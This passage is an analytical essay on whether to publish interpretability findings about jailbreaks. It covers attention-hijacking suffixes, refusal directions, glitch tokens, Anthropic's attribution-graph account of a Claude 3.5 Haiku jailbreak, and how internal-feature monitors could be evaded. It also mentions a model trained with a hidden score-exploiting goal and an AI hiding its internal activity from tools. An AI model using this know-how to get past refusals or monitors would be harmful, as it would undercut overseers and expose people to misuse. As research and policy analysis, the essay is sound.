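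Halving an attack's success rate helps less when the attacker can keep trying. Suppose the defense cuts the success rate of each suffix from 60% to 30%. An attacker with five suffixes that succeed independently would still have an 83% chance that at least one works, compared with 99% before. In practice, suffixes that all rely on the same flow would tend to fail together, which would lower the attacker's chance.

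The reduction would probably also be smaller against an attacker who knows about the defense and searches for suffixes that survive it. Zou and colleagues point out that detectors meant to stop attacks on image classifiers had all eventually failed, because attackers learned to fool the detector and the classifier together.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, allows a more even comparison because it reports both effects as changes in attack success. It examines "sinks", tokens that draw far more attention than the others. Strengthening the influence of sinks in a suffix raised attack success by up to 276%, to 3.76 times its original level. Weakening it lowered success by up to 84%, to about a sixth of that level. Both figures are maximums, and the defensive effect was larger when the two are compared as ratios. Attackers' apparent advantage in the 2025 results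 may therefore come from the choice of numbers rather than from the mechanism.

### Who can use the finding

Weakening hijacking requires changing the computation inside the model, which a company can do to its own model. An outsider who wants to use the stronger attack on a closed model has to rely on transfer.

The 2023 results show that suffixes transfer unreliably between models, and that improving a suffix on the original model doesn't always improve it on others. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success on the commercial models rose at first and then began to fall, although the suffix was still slowly improving on the models used to make it. The suffix had apparently become too specialized to those models. A fivefold gain on Gemma2-2B might therefore bring a much smaller gain on a commercial model, or none.

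An attacker can leave the defense out of an open-weight model. The stronger attack is also of little use there, because simpler methods can stop the model from refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended on a simple pattern of internal activity. Removing this pattern largely disabled refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

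The practical value of the 2025 finding therefore depends mostly on closed models, where the defender can apply it directly and the attacker can't. This favors publication if the companies use the defense and it works on their models. The June 2025 results come from small models, so they don't establish whether it would. A second model that monitors conversations may also stop a suffix that hijacks the main model's attention.

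If companies ignored the finding, it would not improve their defenses, but attackers could still use it to make better suffixes on open-weight models and test whether they work on other models. Withholding the attack code might have slowed some attackers, but a skilled reader who knew that universal suffixes are strong hijackers could probably work out both the defensive and offensive uses.

### Related findings about refusal

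Later work complicates the idea that a single pattern underlies refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, given for reasons such as safety, missing abilities or unclear requests. Each set has its own direction in the model's internal activity, but the directions share a core. A fix aimed at one kind of refusal may therefore affect the others, and strengthening refusals in general risks making the model turn down harmless requests too.

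The attention-sink study connects this line of research to suffixes. It reports that sinks act by suppressing the refusal direction a little more in each layer. If that is right, hijacking and the loss of the refusal signal are two parts of the same process, and a developer could try to interrupt it at either point.

Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) set out to build attacks from the start. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, they used knowledge of the internals of small open-weight models to jailbreak them in minutes or seconds, with success rates of 80% to 95%.

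### The attribution graphs of 2026

Some studies of how jailbreaks work inside a model produce nothing that attackers or defenders can use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) diagrammed how features inside Llama-2-7B influence one another. They compared the diagrams for 30 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmless prompt and a related jailbreak attempt, but only four of the jailbreak attempts succeeded.

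The researchers tested four measures of how the diagrams differed. Only "path rerouting", which tracks how much the strongest chains of influence change, was clearly related to success (r = 0.46, p = 0.010). A standard correction for testing four measures would raise the p-value to 0.04, which is still just significant. But the result depends on four successes, and the model's responses were cut off after ten tokens, which makes it hard to tell refusals from answers. For example, one response counted as a success began with the model describing itself as responsible and ethical.

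All four successes came from prompts that moved from a harmless subject to a harmful one. These four had the highest rerouting scores of the 11 prompts of this type, which would happen by chance once in 330 times. However, the researchers defined the group after seeing the results, and one of the four successes had originally been in a different category.

The correlation fell to 0.21, which is not significant, when Wagle and colleagues extended the analysis from the model's first six layers to its first sixteen. They blame poor reconstruction of the model in some layers, including layers 3 and 5. But the original analysis also included both of those layers, and the reconstruction captured only 21% of the variation in layer 3 and 44% in layer 5. Their explanation therefore also casts doubt on the stronger correlation in the first six layers.

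A larger test with 500 new pairs was inconclusive. The harmless and harmful prompts in these pairs had unrelated subjects, so their diagrams shared no paths to compare, and the rerouting score was zero every time, including for the 42 attacks that succeeded. The need for a matching harmless prompt would be a serious obstacle to using the measure as a defense, because a company that monitors conversations sees only the attacker's prompt.

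The study's abstract states that targeted interventions made the model more robust, but in the experiments they did not. For each of the four successful attacks, the researchers switched off the three features that had become most active, and the model still didn't refuse. They suggest that the attacks act through many features at once. If so, a list of the most active features would be little help in repairing the model.

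The study mainly adds weak evidence that jailbreaks don't all work the same way inside a model, so a defense against suffix hijacking might do nothing against a gradual change of subject. Its four failed attempts to restore refusals by switching off features are too few to show whether the method could work. An intervention that restored refusals 40% of the time would still fail all four times in about 13% of such experiments.

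## Published findings about the internals of deployed models

The studies of suffixes and attribution graphs examined the internals of small open-weight models, but researchers have also published such findings about models in wide use. In February 2023, two researchers released a list of strings that made OpenAI's models misbehave, and in March 2025 Anthropic explained how a jailbreak worked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its own products.

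### How token embeddings led to the strings

OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During training, a model learns an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers it uses whenever the token appears. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so researchers can treat the embeddings as points and measure the distances between them.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered faults in the vocabulary by accident while at SERI-MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. They were building a program that finds prompts likely to produce a chosen output (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, 2023). To understand the embeddings, they sorted them into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the center of each one. They expected typical members of the cluster, but the same few odd strings kept turning up, including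 " SolidGoldMagikarp", and these rarely belonged to the cluster in question.

Their first guess, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings, was wrong. Many of them turned out to be unusually close to the average of the whole vocabulary:

c = (1/N) Σ eᵢ and dᵢ = ‖eᵢ − c‖

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, N is the number of tokens, and dᵢ is the token's distance from the average embedding, c. In GPT-J, an open-weight model from another developer that uses the same vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is about 0.06 from the average, while most tokens are about 1 away (Watkins, 2024, *′ petertodd’’s last stand*).

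When the two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, responded to similar requests with evasions, unrelated words and insults. The researchers told Vice for *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* that the models could repeat such a string correctly if one letter was changed.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested the entire vocabulary by asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. This left a few thousand candidates, which they narrowed to 374 by giving them to ChatGPT in lists of 50. They judged about 241 of these "merely confused", such as word fragments that ChatGPT completed into whole words, and published a list of 141 strings with stranger effects.

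The full test shows that the embeddings could greatly shorten a search for these "glitch tokens". Someone trying tokens in random order would need about 354 attempts on average to reach one of the 141. But at least 36 of the 50 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the average in GPT-J are on the list, so someone choosing at random from those 50 would need only about 1.4 attempts. Because the models shared a vocabulary, white-box access to one had produced a very good map of failures in two others that the researchers could only query. A model with a different vocabulary would have required a different map.

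The probable cause is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from fairly raw web text but trained the models on a more carefully selected set. Some usernames and bits of computer code were frequent enough in the raw text to get their own tokens but hardly appeared in the training text, so the models learned almost nothing about what to do with them. Several of these strings were the names of Reddit users who had spent years counting upward together, one post at a time.

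The tokens' position near the average was a good enough clue for finding them, but it is less well explained. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, one reader argued that it arose because GPT-2 uses the same numbers to read tokens and to predict them, so the pattern might not hold for GPT-3. Another pointed out that GPT-J doesn't use the same numbers for both.

### Publication and OpenAI's response

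The post appeared on February 5, 2023, on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It contained the full list of strings, and the two researchers put their code on GitHub. Vice's article mentions no advance warning to OpenAI, though the researchers may have warned the company privately. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. One commenter wondered whether researchers should keep such findings to themselves, at least until OpenAI declared a model reliable.

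On February 14, nine days after publication, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. The older models still misbehaved in the playground, OpenAI's public website for testing its models.

Watkins came to doubt that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT. In his 2024 retrospective, he argues that the company probably switched ChatGPT around that time to a version with a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. That alone would explain the change, because a model with a new vocabulary can split an old string into smaller, more familiar pieces. If he is right, the timing was a coincidence, and the case is poor evidence that publication made the company act.

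The older model, davinci-instruct-beta, also changed. In early 2023, one string made it insult the user every time. By the end of the year, the model did so in about 3% of attempts and repeated the string correctly in the rest. Watkins thought OpenAI was unlikely to have altered an outdated model because of glitch tokens, and the reason for the change remains unknown.

OpenAI retired davinci-instruct-beta and the other GPT-3 models on January 4, 2024, so at least some of the published list worked on a model in public use for about eleven months. OpenAI had announced the retirement six months earlier in *GPT-4 API general availability*, saying it wanted to free up computing capacity and concentrate on chat models, which by then accounted for 97% of GPT use through its API. OpenAI didn't mention glitch tokens in the notice. Watkins objected to the retirement because it ended his research. Nobody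 outside OpenAI could study GPT-3 any longer, and some of the strangest behavior didn't show up reliably in GPT-2 or GPT-J.

### What glitch tokens were worth to an attacker

Anyone with the list could make ChatGPT stall or talk nonsense. The more serious risk was to products built on GPT-3. If a company used the model to sort customer messages, for example, a customer could disrupt the sorting by including one of the strings. But insults and wrong words are of little use to a jailbreaker, and the post didn't show that the strings could get a model to help with a crime.

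*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) warns that glitch tokens can sometimes bypass content filters, but it describes a possibility rather than a known attack with the 2023 strings. The 2025 threat reports from Google and Anthropic could hardly have included attacks on GPT-3, because OpenAI had retired it at least a year earlier. There is no documented attack, and little reason to think that anyone would have documented one.

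The prompt-finding program the two researchers had set out to build may have been more useful to attackers than the strings. They listed "generating adversarial inputs" among its uses, and Shoemaker (2025) notes in *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* that attackers use the same technique. Zou and colleagues published a similar method for finding suffixes less than six months after the post, but the similarity doesn't establish that they drew on it. A commenter had already pointed to a 2019 paper with a similar program, so the post probably taught skilled attackers little about generating prompts.

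Developers gained more, because other researchers turned an accidental discovery into a routine test. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents automatic methods for detecting undertrained tokens, and notes that people had already observed them in a variety of models. In *GlitchProber* (2024), Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a classifier to spot glitch tokens from a model's internal activity, then brought that activity back into the range of normal tokens. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the problem strings into different tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

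### How to build an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on March 27, 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with full access to the model. It had been released in October 2024 and was Anthropic's lightweight model for everyday use when the paper was published. The researchers used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps that lead from one prompt to one word of the answer. Wagle and colleagues later drew diagrams of this kind for Llama-2-7B.

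A language model alternates between attention and layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each token. These neurons are hard to interpret because a single one usually responds to many unrelated things, so the first step is to replace them. The researchers trained a substitute made up of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labeled a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which might all be about Texas, for instance.

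The substitute doesn't match the real model exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also copy the real model's attention pattern and hold it fixed. The result gives the same output as Claude on that prompt, but the error terms and the attention pattern are unexplained.

The researchers can now calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the next word of the answer. A feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The full graph of these contributions is too large to read, so the researchers remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.

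For example, the model correctly completes a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also shows a weaker, direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The final step is to test the graph on the real model, because the substitute may reach the same answer in a different way. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the real model used the intermediate step.

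### Why the refusal came late

The researchers applied the method to a jailbreak that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked for help making a weapon but disguised the key word, so the model had to work it out. The model wrote the word, gave a sentence of basic information and then refused to continue. It refused immediately when a user made the same request openly.

The graph suggests that separate groups of features each contributed a piece of the word, and that the pieces came together only in the output. Until the model had written the word, it had no internal representation of a dangerous request that could activate its refusal features.

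That doesn't explain why the model continued after writing the word. At that point, features for the weapon were active, but they had not combined with the part of the prompt that asked for instructions. Two features that might be related to harmful requests reached only about 30% and 10% of their levels for the open request. To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated a feature for making the weapon at ten times the level it later reached, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general had much less effect. It raised the probability of a refusal to 6% at most and did not make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength.

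After the model restated the request in its own words, the features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their usual level. By then it had begun a sentence, and the tendency to finish it competed with the tendency to refuse. At one point, the probability of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. In the graph, features that mark the start of a new sentence combined with features for harmful requests to produce the refusal.

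The evidence for this last step is mixed. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features but held the attention pattern fixed, the model still refused, only more directly. When they let attention change in response, the model went on complying. The features clearly matter, but much of their effect must pass through attention, which the graph leaves out.

Lindsey and colleagues also saw how an attacker could use the finding to delay the refusal. They changed the prompt accordingly, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. The developer's own researchers thus published both an explanation of a deployed model's internals and an improved attack that came directly from it.

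### How much the graphs explain

The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what happens inside the model, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior they could explain. The published examples are the ones that worked best.

If the method explains only some jailbreaks, it is more useful to an attacker, who may need only one explanation, than to a developer. Suppose it has a 25% chance of explaining each jailbreak, independently of the others. Someone who studies ten jailbreaks then has a 94% chance of explaining at least one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of explaining all ten. In practice, an explanation doesn't always suggest a better attack, and a developer can also learn from a single case.

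The researchers are cautious about relying on the method for safety because they think it would be quite likely to miss important computation. A search that found nothing wrong should therefore only slightly reassure a developer. But when a graph works, a trained person can often see its main mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, although checking takes longer.

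### What outsiders could take from the Haiku study

Outsiders couldn't repeat the analysis on Claude 3.5 Haiku without the model's weights, but anyone who could prompt the model could use the conclusion. For a closed model, a plain-language explanation of a weakness may therefore be more sensitive than the millions of numbers behind it, which are useless without access to the model's internal activity.

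The added danger was probably small in this case. The researchers compare the model's difficulty in stopping with the tendency that existing "prefill" attacks exploit, where the attacker supplies the beginning of a compliant answer, so attackers already had a way to use it. The jailbreak was also fragile, since slight changes of wording could make the model refuse early, and the information it obtained was very basic.

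Claude 3.5 Haiku is now several generations old, and its successors may or may not share the weakness. The researchers ask whether other jailbreaks also depend on a failure to combine information from the prompt with information from the answer. If they do, the finding could help attackers target newer models, and developers could use it to train models to stop partway through an answer.

The study diagnosed a flaw in a model that was still in use, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic later fixed the flaw. The study's influence on later attacks would also be hard to trace, because attackers rarely name their sources. Someone who found a similar trick might have learned it from the study, from prefill attacks or by trial and error.

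### The tools released in May 2025

Two months after the study, Anthropic released a library that lets other people draw attribution graphs. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the company writes that it wants anyone to be able to build on the research, because understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities. The announcement doesn't discuss misuse.

The library works with popular open-weight models. Anthropic gives Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion) as examples. Users can also explore graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, without installing anything. They can share their graphs, change a feature's activity and see how the output changes.

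These tools make white-box research easier on models whose weights were already public, but they don't expose Claude's internals. The main risk is again that attacks developed on those models will transfer to Claude. Ben-Tov and colleagues' work on Gemma2-2B shows that studying a model that small can improve attacks, although Wagle and colleagues' graphs of Llama-2-7B did not improve them.

### Reporting internal analyses of new models

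Developers usually describe a new model's safety tests in a system card, a public document that accompanies the release. An analysis of the model's internals is harder to disclose safely than a test score, because readers may learn from it how to cause the behavior it describes.

One experiment in the 2025 study produced the kind of result that a developer might have to report. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model with a hidden goal of getting high scores by exploiting known biases in the automated scoring systems used in training. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those biases that was active in all 100 of the short chats they tested, but in only one when they presented the same sentences without the chat format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of one biased habit, adding an unrequested verse to a poem, from about 48% to about 12%.

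If a developer found something similar in a product, it could choose how much detail to publish. A statement saying only that the audit had found a hidden goal and that retraining had reduced its effects would give attackers little to use and outside experts little to check. A description of the situations that trigger the behavior would help both groups. The features' exact numbers would help researchers who have the weights. For a closed model, those researchers are normally the developer's own staff, but anyone could use the numbers immediately if the model's weights were open.

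### When a safeguard reads internal features

The stakes are higher if a company uses internal features to catch attacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists monitoring as one way this research could support safety and malicious exploitation as one of its risks. When a company monitors a model this way, the same finding can help the company detect attacks and help attackers exploit the model.

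A simple monitor gives the model's internal activity a score:

s = w · h

The list h describes the activity at some point in the model's computation, and w gives the weight of each number in h. The company blocks the conversation if the score s exceeds a threshold. Someone who knows w and can read h, as is possible with an open-weight model, can search privately for prompts that keep the score low and still produce a harmful answer. Without the weights, an attacker can't calculate the score, but may still benefit from knowing which concepts the monitor responds to and when it checks for them.

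The Haiku jailbreak shows why a monitor's timing matters. Suppose a monitor had been set to react when features for a harmful request reached half their usual level. If it had checked only when the model wrote the disguised word, it would have missed the request, because the levels were 30% and 10%. If it had kept checking the features for making the weapon, it would have reacted a few words later, when they reached 80%. A company could use this finding to improve its monitor, but an attacker who knew that the monitor stopped checking early could focus on disguises that last until it stops.

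Such knowledge can also help the attacker avoid detection. Suppose that 10% of an attacker's prompts get past the model's own refusals, and that the monitor flags 95% of all prompts, whether or not the model refuses them. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of succeeding unnoticed. If the company closes an account after 20 flags, the attacker has about a 10% chance of an unnoticed success before the account closes. If a published finding helps the attacker write prompts that the monitor flags only half the time, the chance per attempt rises to 5%, and the chance before the account closes rises to about 85%.

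Some internal safeguards don't become weaker when people know how they work. The glitch-token detector of Zhang and colleagues also reads internal activity, but a developer can check all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary before release, and an attacker who knows the detector can't add a new one. Nobody can check every possible prompt in advance, because even ten tokens from that vocabulary can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences. A company that publishes details of a prompt monitor therefore has to expect attackers to find inputs it never tested. It can limit the damage by retraining the monitor first, which usually takes much less work than retraining the model.

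## Whether to publish interpretability findings openly

Most of the researchers discussed so far published their findings in full, often with code. Some weighed the risks first, but each team decided for itself how to do that. Since 2020, several researchers have proposed more general ways to decide what to publish and how widely, although not all of them had jailbreaks in mind.

### A framework from the dispute over GPT-2

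In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. The company described its gradual release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

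Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that software might be the wrong comparison. They proposed a framework for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers little if they can't apply the knowledge, or if they would have discovered it anyway or learned it from one another. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

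Defenders may also already know about the problem or be unable to act on the finding. How much they gain from publication also depends on how many more people will then work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

A simplified calculation shows how these factors trade off. Suppose that a share q of attackers would find a flaw on their own, and that a larger share a could exploit it once somebody published it. The flaw lasts for a time L if nobody publishes it and a time T if somebody does. If the harm is proportional to the number of attackers who can use the flaw and the time they have, publishing reduces harm when:

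a × T < q × L

The difference a − q is the share of attackers who could use the flaw but would not find it themselves. If 10% of attackers would find the flaw and 50% could use it, publication reduces harm only if it cuts the flaw's life to less than a fifth. If nobody can fix the flaw, it lasts equally long whether or not it is published (T = L), and publication adds harm unless everyone who could use the flaw would have found it anyway. Telling only the developer reduces the harm to q × T, which is less than the harm from publishing (a × T) or telling nobody (q × L), provided that the developer acts as quickly in private as under public pressure.

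Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing or that most of it is already in the literature. If everyone accepted this excuse, nobody would hold anything back, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose the policy they would like the whole field to follow. Zou and colleagues used the excuse in 2023 when they noted that similar techniques had already appeared in print. Rejecting the excuse seems right when it relies on papers that others might write later, but harsh when it relies on papers that already exist, because attackers can read those whatever the field decides.

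### Why software may be a poor guide

Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and usually reaches users automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws themselves. Publishing a flaw after warning the software's maker therefore tends to help defenders.

In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

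Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because it often exploits social habits that are hard to change. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detecting AI output may not solve the problem either. The makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, found that the articles left after their detector filtered the output were harder to detect.

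"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. The paper considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh a loss of security.

Their main argument doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because it treats AI as the weapon and society as the target, whereas the first target of a jailbreak is the model itself. A company can change a hosted model centrally, much as it can change a website. But it usually has to retrain the model or add a filter, because there is no faulty line of code to replace, and either may miss variants of the attack or block harmless requests. A jailbreak of a hosted model therefore falls somewhere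 between a website bug and the master key. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is very close to the master key, because everyone who has a copy of the model would have to replace it.

They also expected large technology companies to be the defenders most likely to make discoveries on their own, and so to learn less from publications. This fits jailbreaks well. In an extreme example, OpenAI ran 700,000 hours of automated searches before releasing GPT-5.6. An outside finding would help the company only if those searches had missed it.

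### The 2023 debate was about faster progress

In April 2023, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed sharing interpretability findings less widely the riskier they are. The riskiest findings would go only to a few trusted people. Others could go on a specialist forum, then into a public preprint and finally to a large conference. They advised caution because nobody can take back a publication. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the good and most of the harm, so several harmless publications would be little evidence that the next one is safe.

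In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported interpretability research but urged researchers to keep it private once it could significantly advance AI's capabilities. He wanted a network of people in different organizations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to build more powerful models. He didn't think the field was close to advancing capabilities that much in 2023, and he considered privacy more urgent for research aimed directly at capabilities.

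Both proposals mainly address the worry that understanding models will make it easier to build stronger ones before anyone can control them. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers on improving language models that were motivated by Anthropic's work on "induction heads", a mechanism that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. They knew of no case where making a network easier to interpret had also made it more capable. They did not list jailbreaks among the risks.

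The same finding can rank very differently on the two worries. The explanation of the Claude 3.5 Haiku jailbreak would hardly help anyone build a stronger model, so a scale based on AI progress would rate it as safe to publish widely, even though an attacker might learn something from it. Conversely, a discovery about how networks store information could speed up AI development without helping anyone get past a refusal. Graded circulation could also work for jailbreak findings, but the grades would have to be based on something other than AI progress.

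A few months earlier, Hobbhahn (2022) had been more optimistic, arguing in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that interpretability generally helps alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, more than it helps capabilities. Someone checking a network for danger can immediately use a tool that reveals what the network is doing, while someone who wants a stronger network still has to invent the improvement. He also thought understanding was nearly essential for alignment, whereas developers can improve capabilities by trial and error.

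He borrowed the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without giving anyone a new weapon, while making a virus more dangerous to study it creates the threat first and may not lead to a defense. Interpretability tools are like the vaccine because they work on existing models, so nobody has to build a more dangerous model to use them.

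For jailbreaks, the first of these arguments often supports the opposite conclusion. Somebody who learns why a refusal comes late can try a new wording within minutes, while the developer has to retrain the model and check for side effects. Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the Haiku jailbreak just by changing the prompt. Hobbhahn conceded that understanding one specific phenomenon might give defenders almost no advantage over attackers, and a single jailbreak is such a phenomenon. His argument is stronger for general tools, such as programs that search a model's whole vocabulary for glitch tokens.

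### Advice on attackers from November 2026

Barez and colleagues explicitly discuss attackers in their November 2026 survey. They call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can be used for both protection and attack. For instance, a study of how a model recognizes dangerous requests could help someone write requests that the model doesn't recognize. Methods for correcting a model's false beliefs can equally well be used to plant them.

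They advise researchers to weigh the possible harm before publishing detailed analyses of behavior that matters for safety, and to keep such analyses private when the harm is too great. Anyone who has analyzed the failures of a deployed model should work with its developer to fix them before publishing. Developers should combine several safeguards that work in different ways and test them against attackers who know everything about the safeguards.

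Barez and colleagues nevertheless oppose restricting interpretability research itself. They argue that learning how complex systems work has often strengthened both attack and defense, and that openness lets outsiders check results and discover hidden failures. The historical argument is rather weak, because one side can gain much more than the other even when both gain. But restricting the field would also stop the many studies that have nothing to do with getting past safeguards.

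The advice on deployed models is the most useful part for jailbreak research, and it would have covered the glitch tokens and the 2023 suffixes. The advice is less clear for open-weight models. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied Gemma2-2B, which Google can't repair on other people's computers, so working with Google first would have protected few existing users. Barez and colleagues also don't explain what researchers should do when a developer tries and fails to fix a flaw.

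A sufficiently capable AI model might also learn from published methods how to arrange its internal activity so that known tools no longer reveal what it is doing. That would be a reason to keep some tests unpublished even when no human attacker could use them. This is still a conjecture, and a much weaker reason for secrecy than a jailbreak that works today.

### What openness achieves

Full publication has already exposed errors in the literature on jailbreaks. Readers could check Wagle and colleagues' abstract against the experiments in the paper, and could see that some of Munshi and colleagues' cell counts are inconsistent. A developer who had seen only a private summary of either study might have relied on the error.

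A few trusted reviewers with full access could have caught both errors, which is a reason to share details with some people but not necessarily to publish them. However, a small group of reviewers tends to consist of people who already know one another. Newcomers and researchers at less prominent institutions may be the most willing to challenge an established result, but they can't replicate work they haven't seen.

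Outside scrutiny also matters because companies have an interest in making their models look safe. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which hides the techniques behind numbers, shows that such scrutiny doesn't always require attack details, since customers can compare the models without learning how to break them. But outsiders can't check whether the hidden techniques' scores are accurate.

The oldest argument for openness comes from cryptography. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defense that depends on secrecy may fail without warning once somebody learns how it works. Barez and colleagues apply the same idea when they recommend testing safeguards against fully informed attackers.

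But Kerckhoffs's principle is about how to design a defense, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the flaws of one that falls short. The user of a good cipher can replace a stolen key in seconds, while a model's tendency to refuse has no small secret part the developer could replace. Disclosing how a defense works does little harm when the developer can check every case in advance, as with glitch tokens, but nobody can check every possible prompt.

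Another argument for openness is that outsiders can help with repairs. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who compared open-source software with military defenses. Publishing code helps its defenders because outsiders who spot a flaw can help correct it, while an army keeps the location of its land mines secret because it has little to learn from strangers. The developer of a closed model is somewhere in between, since it can learn a great deal from strangers who report jailbreaks, but only its own staff can retrain the model.

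The most serious objection to openness is that many behavioral flaws have no quick fix. OpenAI's progress against jailbreaks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came with a new model rather than a patch, and some attacks still worked. If publishing a flaw doesn't get it fixed sooner, then by the calculation above, publication can only increase the harm.

Yet people who rely on a model may need to know about a flaw precisely because nobody can fix it. A hospital could deny the model access to patient records or choose a different model. Shevlane and Dafoe object that letting users decide means little if they have no good options. That objection is weak for the hospital, which has options, but strong for victims of a fraud committed with a jailbroken model, who never chose to use it. The hospital needs to know that the flaw exists and how serious it is, which researchers can often explain without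 revealing how to exploit it.

### A method, a map and the prompts behind it

Researchers can usually publish some of their work and withhold the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe list several levels of release, from basic results, through detailed results, code and data, to easy-to-use tools, and recommend comparing them. For a sensitivity map, the main options are to publish the general method for making it, the aggregate map showing which types of input make the model fail, or the prompts that produced the failures.

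| Factor | General method | Aggregate map | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery by attackers | Likely for simple searches, less so for findings about internals | Cheap on a weak model, costly on a strong one | Cheap on a weak model, costly on a strong one |
| Skill needed to use it | High without a coding agent | Moderate | Almost none |
| Main gain for defenders | A test for any model, even before release | A guide to where repairs are needed | Exact tests of a repair, and a check on the judge |
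| Effect of a fix on its value to attackers | Small | Large if the fix covers whole regions | Large, but only for those prompts |
| Ease of spreading the fix | Varies with each flaw found | Easy for a hosted model, very hard for an open-weight one | Easy for a hosted model, very hard for an open-weight one |

Whether attackers could find the same information themselves depends more on how well the target model resists attack than on whether the release is a map, a set of working prompts or a method. FAR.AI's random search was cheap on Grok 4.5, so a map of that model or a set of working prompts would tell attackers little that they couldn't soon find out. The same search found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol. Discovering a method takes an idea rather than money. Many people could think of having one model rewrite prompts for another, but few criminals would discover attention hijacking by themselves.

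Which attackers benefit from a release depends on how much skill it takes to use. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code is most useful to less skilled attackers, since the best ones can rebuild it from the paper. They add that a new insight is most useful to skilled attackers who couldn't quite have reached it alone. Prompts take the least skill, because anyone who can copy text can use them. An attacker with only a map has to turn the description of a cell into a prompt that works. If the method is also public, a program can do this, so withholding the prompts for the 2026 maps of weak models would have added little protection.

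The order is roughly reversed for how long the danger lasts. A company can block a published prompt quickly, though close variants may survive. A map remains useful to attackers until the company repairs the regions it shows. A method can produce new maps and prompts for every later model. Prompts therefore tend to cause harm soon after release, while methods may cause harm over years. Open-weight models are the exception, because a prompt that works on a downloaded copy will always work on that copy.

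Different groups need different parts of this research for defense. Prompts are valuable to the model's developer and a few evaluators, who can all get them privately, so publishing them would mainly give attackers access. Publishing a general method can help developers the researchers don't know about, including small companies with no safety team to contact. Customers and regulators who want to compare models may need only the coarse totals from a map.

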